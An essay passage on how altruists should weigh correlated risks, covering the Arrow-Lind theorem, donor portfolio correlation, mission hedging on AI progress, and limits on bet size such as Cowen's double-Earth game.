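Suppose the warehouses work exactly when the world turns out better than the median. Her weights on those worlds run from 0 to 1 and average ½, so she values the programme at 250 lives, the same value she gave an even chance of saving 1,000 when she ignored the rest of the world. Background uncertainty can't average out the programme's risk, because the programme always fails when the world does badly. She values the stockpile, which works in the worst half of worlds, at 750 lives.

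If her valuation is also concave, the two sets of weights multiply. The table shows how many lives saved for certain each programme is worth if the two worlds in the earlier example are the only possible ones.

| The official's attitude | Warehouses (good world) | Stockpile (bad world) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight valuation, no dislike of risk | 500 | 500 |
| Logarithmic valuation | 333 | 667 |
| Straight valuation, r(p) = p² | 250 | 750 |
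| Logarithmic valuation and r(p) = p² | 143 | 857 |

If background value were spread smoothly over a wide range, instead of having only two possible levels, all four officials would value an independent 50% chance of saving 1,000 people almost as much as saving 500 for certain.

Stochastic dominance doesn't restore their agreement either. Consider a bet that loses 1,000 lives in every world below the median and saves 1,100 in every world above it. Its expected value is 50 lives, but it lowers the chance of reaching any given level of total value in the lower half of the range. The bet therefore can't dominate doing nothing, however uncertain the official is about W. With the logarithmic valuation and the two possible worlds, she would think it as bad as losing 300 lives for certain.

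### The same condition in public investment

Economists had to deal with independence when they argued about whether a government should demand a higher average return from risky projects than from safe ones, as private investors do. Jack Hirshleifer thought it should use the same market prices as everyone else. Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey replied that a government owns so many different projects that the return on one more is practically riskless.

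In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved a theorem that supports neutrality for a different reason. Gardner's *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (1979) quotes their explanation that the result comes from spreading an investment's risk over many people and doesn't require pooling many investments. If n taxpayers share a project's return Z equally, the risk costs each of them about ½·A·Var(Z)/n². The total cost is about ½·A·Var(Z)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

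Suppose 100 million taxpayers share a project that will either gain $3 billion or lose $1 billion, with equal chances. Each taxpayer earns about $50,000 and has a relative risk aversion of 2. Each stands to gain $30 or lose $10, and the risk costs her less than a cent. Across all taxpayers, the risk costs about $800,000, against an expected gain of $1 billion, so the government can practically ignore the risk.

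Now suppose the project gains in a boom, when each taxpayer earns $55,000, and loses in a recession, when she earns $45,000. An extra dollar is worth about one and a half times as much to her in the recession, so together the taxpayers value the project at about $604 million, $396 million below its expected value. Doubling the number of taxpayers would halve the earlier $800,000 discount but would not reduce the $396 million one.

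Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), gave a short proof that shows the role of independence clearly. Let x be a taxpayer's income without the project, and let R be the limit, as the population grows, of her share multiplied by the population size. Once her share is small enough, she gains from the project if E[R·u′(x)] is positive. If R and x are independent, this equals E[R]·E[u′(x)], so only the expected return matters. The smallness argument takes the same step with X and W.

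They thought independence was unrealistic for roads, power and basic industries, whose returns depend heavily on national income. The tax system can also create a correlation where there was none. For example, if the government taxes the project's returns and uses the money to cut income tax, people with high incomes gain more from the project than people with low incomes. Foldes and Rees found that, apart from a few implausible cases, the theorem holds only if the project's returns are untaxed and the government keeps none of them.

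The theorem also requires each person's share to become negligible as the population grows. This doesn't happen with a public good such as clean air, because adding people doesn't reduce each person's benefit.

Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, worked out what remains when independence fails. As a person's share of a project gets smaller, the risk peculiar to the project disappears, but she still values the share at its expected return minus a premium in proportion to

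−Cov(u′(y), z) / E[u′(y)],

where y is her income and z is the project's return. This is the altruist's correction again, with income in place of total good. If the project does well when her income is high, the premium is positive and the project is worth less than its expected return. If it does well when her income is low, it is worth more, and Magill shows that bigger swings then make it more valuable still, because they offset more of the risk she already bears.

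Arrow and Lind stated the independence condition themselves and thought it plausible for many public investments. Lucas and Phaup (2010), in *The Cost of Risk to the Government*, quote the economist Agnar Sandmo, who observed in 1972 that Arrow and Lind's disagreement with Hirshleifer came from this assumption. Hirshleifer assumed that every public project has a private counterpart whose returns rise and fall with its own, which Sandmo thought more realistic for Europe and the United States.

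Lucas and Phaup also think a small bet is worse when its losses come in bad times. They imagine a government that borrows $100 at 5% to buy shares, which will gain 20% in a boom and lose 2% in a recession. On average it makes $4. But in a recession taxpayers have to cover a $7 loss, and spreading that loss among them doesn't change the fact that it comes in a bad year. Lucas and Phaup also cite evidence from studies of share prices that investors get little or no extra return for risks they could have avoided by diversifying. If so, the higher return on risky investments is mainly a reward for bearing shared risk, and a government that ignores that risk leaves out a real cost.

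### Donors whose fortunes move together

So far the weights have come from the official's attitude to total good. Dollars also need weights, even for a donor who values every life equally, because a dollar does less good when a cause already has plenty of money. The same covariance formula applies, with W now standing for everything people spend on the cause and u for the good that spending does.

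Christiano based his 2013 argument on the observation that people tend to give a fixed fraction of their income. If investors do 10% better, charities should have about 10% more money, whether a cause has one donor or a million. A donor who loses everything on a venture unrelated to the market does the cause little harm, but if she loses 10% because the market fell, the other donors have lost money too.

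Investors also have reasons to take on similar risks. If two people's investments have equal average returns but don't move together perfectly, each can reduce her risk by swapping half of her holdings for half of the other's. When everyone makes such trades, most portfolios come to resemble the market. Christiano concluded that a donor's size has little bearing on how much investment risk she should take. That depends mainly on how quickly a cause runs out of good uses for money as total giving grows.

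Suppose a charity receives $20 million in a slump and $40 million in a boom, each equally likely, and the good it does depends logarithmically on its budget. An extra dollar then does twice as much good in the slump. A small donor can keep $1,000 safe or invest it in a fund that doubles in a boom and halves in a slump. The fund returns $1,250 on average, but it is worth the same to the charity as the safe $1,000, because most of the money arrives when an extra dollar does less good. A venture with the same two results, decided by something unrelated to the market, would be worth 25% more than the safe money.

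In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a billionaire saving for his own future, who would do best with 60% of his wealth in stocks and 40% in bonds. The billionaire divides his $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow the 60/40 rule, the last one should too. Controlling only a thousandth of the money gives her no reason to put her whole share in stocks.

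If the total is already split in the best way, the billionaire's choice hardly matters, because moving a dollar from bonds to stocks makes almost no difference, just as the fund and the safe $1,000 were equally good for the charity. A small donor has a strong reason to act only if the other donors have split their money badly. Because she is small, she should then go to an extreme. If they invest too cautiously, she should take as much risk as she can, and if they take even slightly too much, Trammell says she should invest as cautiously as possible.

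Trammell separates the risk specific to one venture from the risk it shares with the wider economy. A small donor needn't mind the first kind. If she alone can bet on a favourable coin toss, she can stake all the money she means to give. Startups are the main real opportunity of this kind. Founders usually can't sell most of their company, because buyers would suspect that it had hidden problems or that the founder would stop working hard. Founders therefore bear the company's specific risk themselves, and on average they should earn something extra for doing so. For most people the extra return is compensation for that risk, but for Sam, the software engineer who gives to charity, it is close to a free gain.

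But startups also tend to rise and fall more sharply than the stock market, and being small doesn't justify ignoring that part of the risk, even for Sam. In Trammell's illustration, the best mix for a whole community of donors would be 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and startups carry twice as much shared risk as stocks. If startups paid only twice as much extra return over bonds as stocks do, a mix of 30% startups and 70% bonds would be just as good. Because startups also pay founders for the risk specific to each company, the best mix contains more than 30% startups, and everyone without a startup should hold only bonds. Founders and other donors should therefore invest in opposite ways, although all of them are small.

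In 2022, several sources of effective altruist funding lost value together, and nobody had offset the shared risk. FTX failed partly because of fraud, but Trammell argues that the timing wasn't entirely a coincidence. Cryptocurrencies crashed that year, stock markets fell, and Meta and Asana, two technology companies that the funding also depended on, lost most of their value. Money held in safe bonds would have been available when the remaining projects needed it most. A commenter replied that US government bonds as a whole lost about 13% in 2022, so only cash or bonds close to repayment would have been safe.

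In the discussion under *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin similarly said that small donors have good reason not to be very risk-averse, but only if they aren't taking the same correlated risks as everyone else in their field. He regretted not having said so earlier.

Trammell's commenter thought the correlation was weak for global health, since droughts and epidemics don't follow the stock market. Trammell accepted that it is probably weaker for the poorest people than for the average investor, but he doubted that it is zero. When the world economy does well, governments and other donors spend more on malaria. Higher wages in Nairobi may also raise the price of food from rural Kenya, leaving farming families better nourished and less likely to die of malaria. He knew of no good estimate of the overall effect.

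The commenter disputes the size of the covariance but not the formula. If the charity's budget rose only from $20 million to $22 million in a boom, the fund would be worth about 21% more than the safe money, and a small donor should buy it. The case for caution is much stronger when a cause depends on a few donors who made their money in the same industry.

Christiano still favoured risky investments. He thought that most causes run out of good opportunities more slowly than a private person runs out of useful things to buy, and he suspected that other altruists were too cautious. Trammell is less sure about the first claim. An estimate for global health implies a relative risk aversion of only 0.375, but he objects that it measures how fast returns would fall if one kind of charitable spending grew and nothing else changed. In a slump, government budgets and poor families' incomes shrink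 too, so the relevant figure is probably higher.

### Expected value with weights

When a bet is small, its value in all these cases is approximately

E[m·X],

where m is how much an extra unit is needed in each possible world, scaled so that its average is 1. For a concave valuation, m is u′(W)/E[u′(W)]. For the risk-weighted official with a straight valuation, it is r′(G(W)). For a donor who values every life equally, it is the good that one more dollar does. If the bet is independent of m, this reduces to E[X], and she can rank her options by plain expected value.

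This rule still lets a small altruist take large risks. It has no penalty for risk specific to one bet, so she doesn't need to diversify for her own sake and can put everything into the option with the highest weighted value. The rule can also favor a bet with a lower expected value if it pays off in outcomes where the need is greatest, and she can choose her investments accordingly.

She needs to know more to apply this rule than to apply plain expected value, though. She could evaluate independent bets without knowing the shape of her valuation or much about W, but for correlated bets she has to judge in which worlds a bet would succeed and how much more a life or a dollar would count there. Two officials who both care only about the total, one with a straight valuation and one with a logarithmic valuation, can fund the same independent programmes for their whole careers and still disagree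 about the warehouses. If the alternative were saving 500 people for certain, the first would fund the warehouses if they could save 1,001 people, and the second only if they could save at least 1,500.

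## How can altruists hold money that pays off when it is most needed?

An altruist can apply this weighted rule to her savings by holding assets that pay well in the worlds where an extra dollar matters most. This is called *mission hedging* or, in its broader form, *mission-correlated investing*.

Suppose a donor wants to make advanced AI safer and plans to give her money away in a few years. A safe asset returns $1.10 per dollar whatever happens. An AI-heavy fund returns $1.60 if AI advances fast and $0.40 if it advances slowly, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The fund returns $1.00 on average, so she would choose the safe asset if she looked only at expected returns.

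But a dollar may do more good in the fast world, perhaps because less time is left to work out how to make the systems safe. Let k be the good a dollar does in the fast world divided by the good it does in the slow one. Measured in slow-world dollars, the safe asset is worth ½ × 1.10k + ½ × 1.10 = 0.55k + 0.55, and the fund is worth ½ × 1.60k + ½ × 0.40 = 0.80k + 0.20. The fund is better if k is above 1.4.

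| k | Safe asset | AI-heavy fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.80 |

At k = 2, the fund does 9% more good than the safe asset, although it leaves her with 9% less money on average. She can put everything into whichever does more good, so she needs to know k.

### Foundations that own what they fight

Philanthropists have mostly argued about such investments as a matter of conscience. An article from the American Economic Association (2019) recalls that the *Los Angeles Times* criticised the Gates Foundation for owning shares in oil companies that, the newspaper reported, harmed the people the foundation was trying to help. Some foundations respond to such criticism by selling the shares. Others keep a "firewall" between their investments and their grants, and seek the highest return for a given level of risk.

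Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, argued that both policies overlook something. Her model, which she believed was the first of this decision, has a foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity such as smoking. It chooses its investments, and then a shock changes both the amount of smoking and the value of the investments. Finally, it spends everything it has on reducing smoking. If U_A is the good that one more dollar would do at that point, moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes the foundation's expected utility in proportion to

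E[U_A]·E[r_j − r_k] + Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k),

where r is an asset's return. (The k here labels an asset and is unrelated to the k above.) This is the covariance formula for small correlated bets again, with the foundation's need for money supplying the weights.

The covariance is a reason to hold tobacco shares if a dollar does more good when more people smoke. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Each extra unit of harm may be worse than the one before, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or a remedy may prevent a fixed proportion of the harm. If an advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, it helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in a country with 20 million. If a dollar does the same good however many people smoke, a foundation gains nothing by hedging.

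Like Trammell, she separates a share's market-wide risk from the risk specific to the firm. Ordinary investors diversify away the firm-specific risk, but a foundation that fights lung cancer may want more of it, because changes in smoking affect tobacco companies and have little effect on the rest of the economy. Market-wide risk can matter too. A charity that trains unemployed people needs money most in recessions, so it should avoid shares that fall with the market. A charity that protects open land may want those shares, because it needs money most in booms, when builders are busiest.

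Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea beyond foundations to donors, governments and even careers. His *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (2018) gives a climate example. A $1 million endowment earns $50,000 from a diversified portfolio whether the world warms by one degree or four. Fossil fuel shares would earn $10,000 in the mild world and $60,000 in the severe one. He assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild world and 100 in the severe world. With even odds, the fossil fuel shares earn less on average, $35,000, but buy more healthy life, 3,050 years compared with 2,750 for the diversified portfolio.

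The example shows an 11% improvement because it counts only one year's profits. If the foundation spent the endowment as well, the totals would be 57,750 and 58,050 years, a difference of about 0.5%. The difference shrinks because most of the money is available in both worlds, and hedging affects only the part that varies.

Hillebrandt preferred investing in companies that cause the harm over companies whose sales are only correlated with it. The World Health Organization could buy shares in makers of medical devices, but the devices might sell badly in a year when people are very ill. Tobacco shares should follow the harm more closely. One commenter on the essay replied that a looser connection still gives some hedge, though a weaker one, and may spare an organisation some embarrassment. Another doubted that the connection is reliable even for oil. Rising demand increases both the price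 of oil and the amount people burn, but when producers find more oil, the price falls while people burn more. A climate donor who had bet on a rising oil price would then be poorer just when warming was worse.

### Does buying the shares make the problem worse?

Most people first object that a donor shouldn't finance what she is trying to stop. Buying existing shares gives the company no money directly, but it can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise capital. Roth Tran reviews the evidence and finds that such effects probably require very large sums. In one model she cites, environmentally minded investors would have to account for at least 20% of all investment in polluting firms before those firms cleaned up. That share of the whole American stock market in 2015 would have been about $5 trillion. *Pricing Investor Impact* (Harris, 2022) estimates that an extra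 dollar of demand for a firm's shares adds about three cents to the firm's assets on average, though the effect may differ greatly between firms.

The three cents that each invested dollar adds to AI companies' assets may not be negligible compared with the gain from hedging. In the AI example with k = 2, moving $1,000 from the safe asset to the fund does as much good as an extra $100 of average giving, and it adds about $30 to those companies' assets. The donor should make the move unless a dollar does more than three times as much harm there as it does good in her hands. At k = 1.5, the gain is only $20, so she should not make the move if a dollar does at least as much harm there as it does good in her hands.

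The estimate also covers only an average firm. Hillebrandt warns that someone who provides the first money for a new tobacco product may cause harm that nobody else would have funded. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI safety, faced this question when he joined the first large funding round of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He has defended a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, partly by arguing that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere. He concedes that backing from safety-minded investors may have helped the company recruit its first staff. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

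Owning shares can bias an investor even if the company didn't need the money. A donor whose fortune is in AI shares may be slower to fund a campaign that would cut their value, and if she gives up the campaigns that would do the most good, k falls too. *Investing in light of AI risk* describes staying out of Nvidia, a maker of AI chips, despite expecting its shares to soar, on the view that slower AI development was safer.

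Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that she wasn't arguing against divestment in general, and that hedging suits only foundations set up to fight a particular activity. A university with oil shares has no such mission, so it has nothing to hedge.

### Hedging and leveraging

Hillebrandt and Roth Tran both describe bad worlds in which money is also especially useful. Jonathan Harris, in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, separates these two conditions. The good a donor does is the money she gives multiplied by the good each dollar does, so the expected good is higher if she tends to give more when each dollar does more good. This doesn't depend on how good or bad the rest of the world is.

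A donor who pays for vaccine delivery may do the most good with her money if a company has just invented a good vaccine. By holding that company's shares, she makes the good outcome better and the bad one slightly worse, which Harris calls *mission leveraging*. Like hedging, this raises the expected good, but it also widens the gap between good and bad outcomes.

That gap matters to a donor with a concave valuation of total good, because her k is multiplied by the value of an extra unit of good in the fast world relative to the slow one. Suppose she values total good logarithmically and a dollar produces twice as much good in the fast world. If the fast world contains half as much value as the slow one, an extra unit of good counts twice as much there, so her effective k is 4 and she buys the AI-heavy fund. If it contains twice as much value, her effective k is 1 and she keeps the safe asset.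 A donor with a linear valuation buys the fund in both cases because her k stays at 2.

### How much is there to gain?

Michael Dickens's *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* examines how much of a portfolio the hedge should take up. The model combines two assets. One is the best ordinary portfolio, which returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 18%. The other is a hedge that returns nothing on average, is equally volatile, and moves only with the *mission target*, the quantity the donor cares about. For a climate donor, the hedge could be oil shares bought with money from selling the rest of the market short.

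Dickens assumes that a dollar's usefulness rises in proportion to the target. If the air contains twice as much carbon dioxide, for example, removing a tonne costs about half as much. The best share of wealth to put in the hedge is then

ρ·σ_b / (γ·σ_h),

where ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the target, σ_b and σ_h are the volatilities of the target and the hedge, and γ is the donor's relative risk aversion. With a correlation of 0.9, a target volatility of 20% and a γ of 2, she should put 50% of her wealth in the hedge and 124% in the ordinary portfolio, borrowing the difference. Over the range of inputs he thought reasonable, the hedge made up between 1.7% and 29% of the investments. It raised expected utility by only 0.01% to 0.3%.

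He explains the small gain by comparing the donor with a baker. A baker with a 10% profit margin loses half his profit if the price of wheat rises by 5%, so he badly needs a hedge. But when a donor's target gets 5% worse, her dollars become only about 5% more useful. If she gives up five percentage points of return to hedge, the hedge has to do unusually well to make up the loss.

In 2022 he applied the model to AI in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. Nobody can measure the volatility of AI progress directly, so he used proxies. Industry revenues varied by 18% to 20% a year, scores on AI benchmarks by about 15%, and forecasts of when general AI would arrive by 4% to 9%. Shares tracked progress poorly. The correlation between benchmark scores and an index of semiconductor companies was 0.17, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market.

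He then asked whether a donor who sells a badly diversified holding should put the money in AI shares or in a diversified portfolio enlarged by borrowing. Compared with a portfolio of global stocks and bonds, AI shares did better if AI progress had a volatility of 20% and a correlation with the shares of at least 0.25. At a volatility of 15% the correlation had to be at least 0.3, and at 10% it had to be at least 0.5, a correlation he considered about the best anyone could hope for. Compared with a more ambitious portfolio that he expected to earn 9%, AI shares did worse in all of these cases. He thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors shouldn't hedge with their next dollar.

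The AI-heavy fund in the worked example follows AI progress perfectly, which is far more favorable to hedging, but Dickens's assumption about usefulness still gives little reason to hedge. Suppose the fast and slow worlds are one standard deviation above and below average progress. Then k is 1.15/0.85, or about 1.35, if the volatility is 15%, and 1.5 if it is 20%. A donor needs k above 1.4 to prefer the fund. To get a k of 3, she would have to think that money's usefulness grows much faster than AI does.

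She might be right. Dickens admits that he more or less made up this part of the model, and his data are from a time when AI was a small part of the business of companies like Google. A donor can now own shares in companies that do almost nothing else, so a correlation well above 0.17 seems possible. The answer also depends on whether she can borrow. A donor who can't should usually skip a hedge that returns nothing, as Dickens assumed in his first essay. In his second, he assumed that AI shares earn 7%, like other American shares, and thought such a donor should probably buy them. If she believes that the market underrates AI, she may also buy the shares for profit, which requires no view about k.

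### Fast worlds may leave no time to spend

The case for a high k is that each discovery about safety matters more when time is short. Dickens compares research to drawing ideas from an urn. If AI is far off, somebody else would probably draw the crucial idea later anyway. That is less likely if AI is close, so a donor who pays for one more draw is less likely to fund a discovery that would have happened without her.

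The same shortage of time can make her money less useful. Researchers need months or years to turn money into results, so a donor who becomes rich a few weeks before the decisive moment can't buy much. Hillebrandt describes an inverted U, in which money first becomes more useful as a problem gets worse, then less useful because it is too late. Dickens also tried a version of the model in which money keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, and found no reasonable inputs that favoured hedging.

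Some of the best hedges are hard to sell. Tallinn has said that his policy doesn't work well if AI arrives very soon, since he can't easily turn shares in private companies into grants. In the worked example at k = 2, if the donor can't sell a tenth of her holding before it is too late, the fund is worth 1.64 in the fast and slow worlds combined, slightly less than the safe asset's 1.65.

### When other donors own the same shares

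So far k has not accounted for other donors, whose wealth may rise and fall with hers. In Christiano's example, promoting vegetarianism is more useful when the meat industry is thriving, so money for it is less valuable if McDonald's folds. But if everyone who cares about vegetarianism goes broke when that happens, money for the cause becomes scarce and is no longer less valuable.

Suppose the good an AI safety cause does is proportional to the logarithm of its budget, and any given budget does twice as much good in the fast world. If all the other donors hold the safe asset, the cause's budget is the same in both worlds and k is 2, so a small donor should buy the AI-heavy fund. If they all hold the fund, the budget is four times as large in the fast world and k falls to 0.5, so a small donor would do 38% more good with the safe asset than with the fund. The fund would be worth buying only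 if a given budget did at least 5.6 times as much good in the fast world, instead of twice as much.

She should be indifferent between the fund and the safe asset if the other donors together hold about 31% in the fund and 69% in the safe asset. That mix gives the cause 1.43 times as much money in the fast world as in the slow one, which brings k down to 1.4. If the other donors depart from it, she should put all her money in one asset or the other, as in Trammell's argument about stocks and bonds. *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* also recommends that altruists consider the combined portfolio of everyone who shares their values.

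Many of the donors who care about AI safety made their money in AI. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, writes in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) that when Anthropic's employees could sell shares in April, they kept so many that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Investors have since valued the company at $965 billion, so those who kept their shares have gained a lot. But in July, companies that make chips and other hardware for AI lost more than $1 trillion in value. The largest funders in effective altruism own similar assets, and Lewars warns that if AI valuations crash, the movement will lose most of its money at once, just when a dollar would do the most good. He recommends selling some of the shares.

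Lewars gives no figure for how much AI safety funding depends on AI shares, and he runs a global health fund that could benefit from donors who spread their money. His argument is strongest for global health. Faster AI doesn't obviously make malaria worse, so k there depends mainly on how rich the other donors are. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, has lowered its funding bar from eight times its benchmark to six as more money has become available, so its last dollar now does about a quarter less good. If more AI wealth lowers the bar further, a dollar for malaria will be worth less in the fast world than in the slow one.

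Faster AI progress can raise both the need for AI safety funding and the supply of it, and these effects pull against each other. Tallinn reasons as a mission hedger because he expects his giving to grow with his wealth and to be needed more if AI progresses faster. Listed grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives part of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He says Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic and a large funder of AI safety, has followed a similar policy. Each man's reasoning could be sound if he were the only one following it, but together they make money plentiful in the worlds they are preparing for.

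A small AI safety donor who starts today therefore needs a stronger reason to buy AI shares than the need for money in fast worlds. Large holders are different because their own sales change the mix. In the example where everyone starts with the AI-heavy fund, the first small donor to sell does 38% more good with her money. This advantage shrinks as others sell, and it disappears once the owners of 69% of the money have sold. Someone who owned all the money should also sell 69% and keep the rest in AI.

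## How large must a bet be before the argument fails?

Premise 2 of the smallness argument is that the possible effects of a choice are tiny beside the total good in the world. It doesn't specify how small they must be, and there is no exact threshold. As a bet puts more of the total at stake, an altruist's valuation curves more between the worst and best results, and expected value goes from being an excellent guide to a bad one. Beyond a certain size, some altruists should refuse the bet however large the prize.

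### Betting a share of everything

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world loses a share f of all its value or gains a share g. An altruist who values total good logarithmically is indifferent when

½·log(1 − f) + ½·log(1 + g) = 0,

which gives g = f/(1 − f). With a relative risk aversion of 2, her valuation is u(W) = −1/W, and the same calculation gives g = f/(1 − 2f). The table shows the gain she needs in each case. It also includes the square root, which has a relative risk aversion of ½.

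| Possible loss | Square root | Logarithm | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005% | 1.01% | 1.02% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 100% | No gain is enough |
| 100% | 300% | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

She doesn't need to know how much value the world contains. The logarithm of W·(1 + g) is log W + log(1 + g), so W adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the comparison. In the other two valuations, W is a common factor, so it cancels there too.

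To accept a toss that could lose a small fraction f of the total, she needs a possible gain of approximately f + γf², where γ is her relative risk aversion. The gain must therefore exceed the loss by a proportion of about γf. If the total were 8 billion lives, a logarithmic altruist would need a possible gain of 1,000.000125 lives to risk 1,000, about 80.8 million to risk 80 million, and 8 billion to risk 4 billion. Altruists can rarely estimate a programme's effects to within 10%, so she could reasonably ignore her risk aversion until about a tenth of the total was at stake.

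The last column shows a different kind of failure. With u(W) = −1/W, a world of size 1 has utility −1, a world half that size has utility −2, and utility stays below 0 however good the world becomes. Losing half of everything therefore lowers her utility by 1, and no gain can raise it by that much. For any relative risk aversion γ above 1, no gain is enough to justify a bet at even odds once the possible loss reaches 1 − 2^(−1/(γ−1)) of the total, which is 29% when γ is 3 and 7% when γ is 10. Better odds raise this limit. If γ is 2, reducing the chance of losing from 50% to 10% raises it from 50% to 90% of the total.

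Refusing every prize may seem stubborn, but accepting a large enough one is also uncomfortable. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, it prefers that probability of some larger finite payoff to the certainty of the first. The logarithmic altruist is reckless as long as something of value is sure to survive. She would accept a 99.9% chance of losing half of everything in return for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a world about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ times as good as this one, while an altruist with a relative risk aversion of 2 would refuse.

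The logarithm has a separate problem when a bet might leave nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the logarithmic altruist would refuse any bet with even a one-in-a-billion chance of total loss, whatever the prize. But the world already has some chance of ending, so all her options score minus infinity and she can't rank them. It makes more sense to give total loss a finite value, as the square root does, or to count whatever would survive. If 1% of all value would survive, the logarithmic altruist would take the coin toss for a prize that made the world a hundred times as good.

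### Dominance has a limit too

A small favourable bet is dominant if there is enough independent uncertainty about W. But if the bet is a coin toss, there is a size of loss beyond which no prize can make it dominant.

The limit is an original derivation rather than one of Mu and colleagues' results, but it starts from their condition. For a background that follows a Laplace distribution with scale s, a bet X is dominant exactly when

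E[e^(−X/s)] ≤ 1.

The condition is exact for this shape because the probability of a world below a given level falls off as a pure exponential in the lower tail. For a coin toss that loses L or wins G, it becomes

½·e^(L/s) + ½·e^(−G/s) ≤ 1.

Raising the prize G brings the second term closer to zero but never makes it negative, so the first term alone must be less than 1. This requires e^(L/s) < 2, or L < s·ln 2. The quartiles of a Laplace distribution lie s·ln 2 on either side of its centre, so L must be less than half the interquartile range.

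Solving for G gives the prize needed for the toss to be dominant. Both amounts in this table are shares of the interquartile range of background value.

| Possible loss | Gain needed for dominance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.014% |
| 10% | 11.6% |
| 25% | 38.6% |
| 40% | 97.5% |
| 49% | 259% |
| 50% | No gain is enough |

The limit doesn't depend on the Laplace shape. It holds for any background whose median lies midway between its quartiles. A quarter of the possible worlds fall below the lower quartile, and the coin comes up heads half the time, so even an infinite prize can raise the chance that total value reaches that level by only one eighth. A loss of more than half the interquartile range would push more than a quarter of the worlds from above that level to below it. The loss happens half the time, so it lowers the chance by more than one eighth. For a lopsided background, the same reasoning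 limits the loss to the distance between the lower quartile and the median.

Tarsney's rough minimum for our uncertainty about total value was an interquartile range of a billion lives. With that range and a Laplace distribution, taking a coin toss that might lose 10 million lives would dominate refusing it if the toss might instead save 10.14 million. A toss that might lose 250 million would have to be able to save 386 million. If the toss might lose 500 million or more, an altruist could refuse it without choosing a dominated option, however many lives it might save. For someone whose uncertainty was a hundred times greater, all these figures would be a hundred times larger.

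### A bet on whether the background exists

The dominance calculations treat the bet as an addition to a world that exists either way, but some bets don't fit that description. The economist Tyler Cowen proposed one to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, in an interview recorded in January 2022, ten months before the exchange collapsed. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Cowen 2022), Bankman-Fried says he feels "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk neutral about social welfare. Cowen then offers him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried asks to assume that the two Earths are in "noninteracting universes", wonders how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, and then accepts the bet as a pure hypothetical.

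The expected result is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, 2% better than doing nothing. An altruist who values total good by its square root values the game at 0.72 and doing nothing at 1, and would need a prize of 3.85 Earths instead of two to accept. Even very slight caution is enough to refuse, since anyone with a constant relative risk aversion above about 0.03 turns the game down. An altruist with logarithmic utility would accept the same odds only on a small stake. She would risk up to about 4% of everything for a 51% chance of winning the same amount, and would prefer to stake 2%.

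Cowen's game also differs in kind from the health official's vaccination programme. Tarsney requires the background to be independent both of the option the agent picks and of how that option turns out. Almost everyone who will ever live on Earth meets this requirement when the official chooses between vaccination programmes, but almost no one does when she chooses whether to play the game, because the outcome of the game determines whether they will live.

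Let F be the value of the Earth and everything that will come from it, and let B be any value the game can't touch, such as the good in lives that people have already lived. If she declines, the total is B + F. If she plays, it is

B + M·F,

where M is 2 with a probability of 51% and 0 otherwise. We could still write this as W + X, with W = B + F and X equal to either F or −F. But X is now exactly as large as the part of W that she is most unsure about, and when she loses, that part of W is gone. The formula W + X then no longer describes a small bet in a world that is uncertain for other reasons.

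If she knows B, the game can't dominate doing nothing, however unsure she is about F. Suppose she thinks F might be anything from a few billion lives to trillions. If she does nothing, the chance that the total will be greater than B is the chance that F is positive. If she plays, it is only 51% of that, even if the prize is a trillion Earths.

Buchak's theory gives a similar result. If the official has r(p) = p² and knows exactly what the Earth's future is worth, she values the game at 0.51² × 2, or 52% of that amount. Suppose instead that the future's value, F, is uncertain. Playing changes the chance of getting at least x from P(F ≥ x) to 0.51·P(F ≥ x/2). Squaring this probability and integrating over x again gives 52% of the value she puts on the uncertain future. Her uncertainty nearly doubled the value of the vaccination gamble, but it doesn't raise the value of this game relative to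 not playing.

Only uncertainty about B can do the work that uncertainty about W did before. If B follows a Laplace distribution, and we treat the value of the Earth's future as known, the condition for dominance becomes

0.49·e^(F/s) + 0.51·e^(−F/s) ≤ 1.

This holds when s is at least 25 times F, an interquartile range of about 35 times the value of the Earth's whole future. A background that wide would have to come from beyond the Earth, if it exists at all.

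### Playing again

Cowen also asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing, and suggested that this would lead to nonexistence by way of the St. Petersburg paradox. The paradox concerns a game whose prize doubles with each successful toss, so its expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried answered that playing on might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Both outcomes are possible, but nonexistence becomes far more likely as the game continues.

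| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
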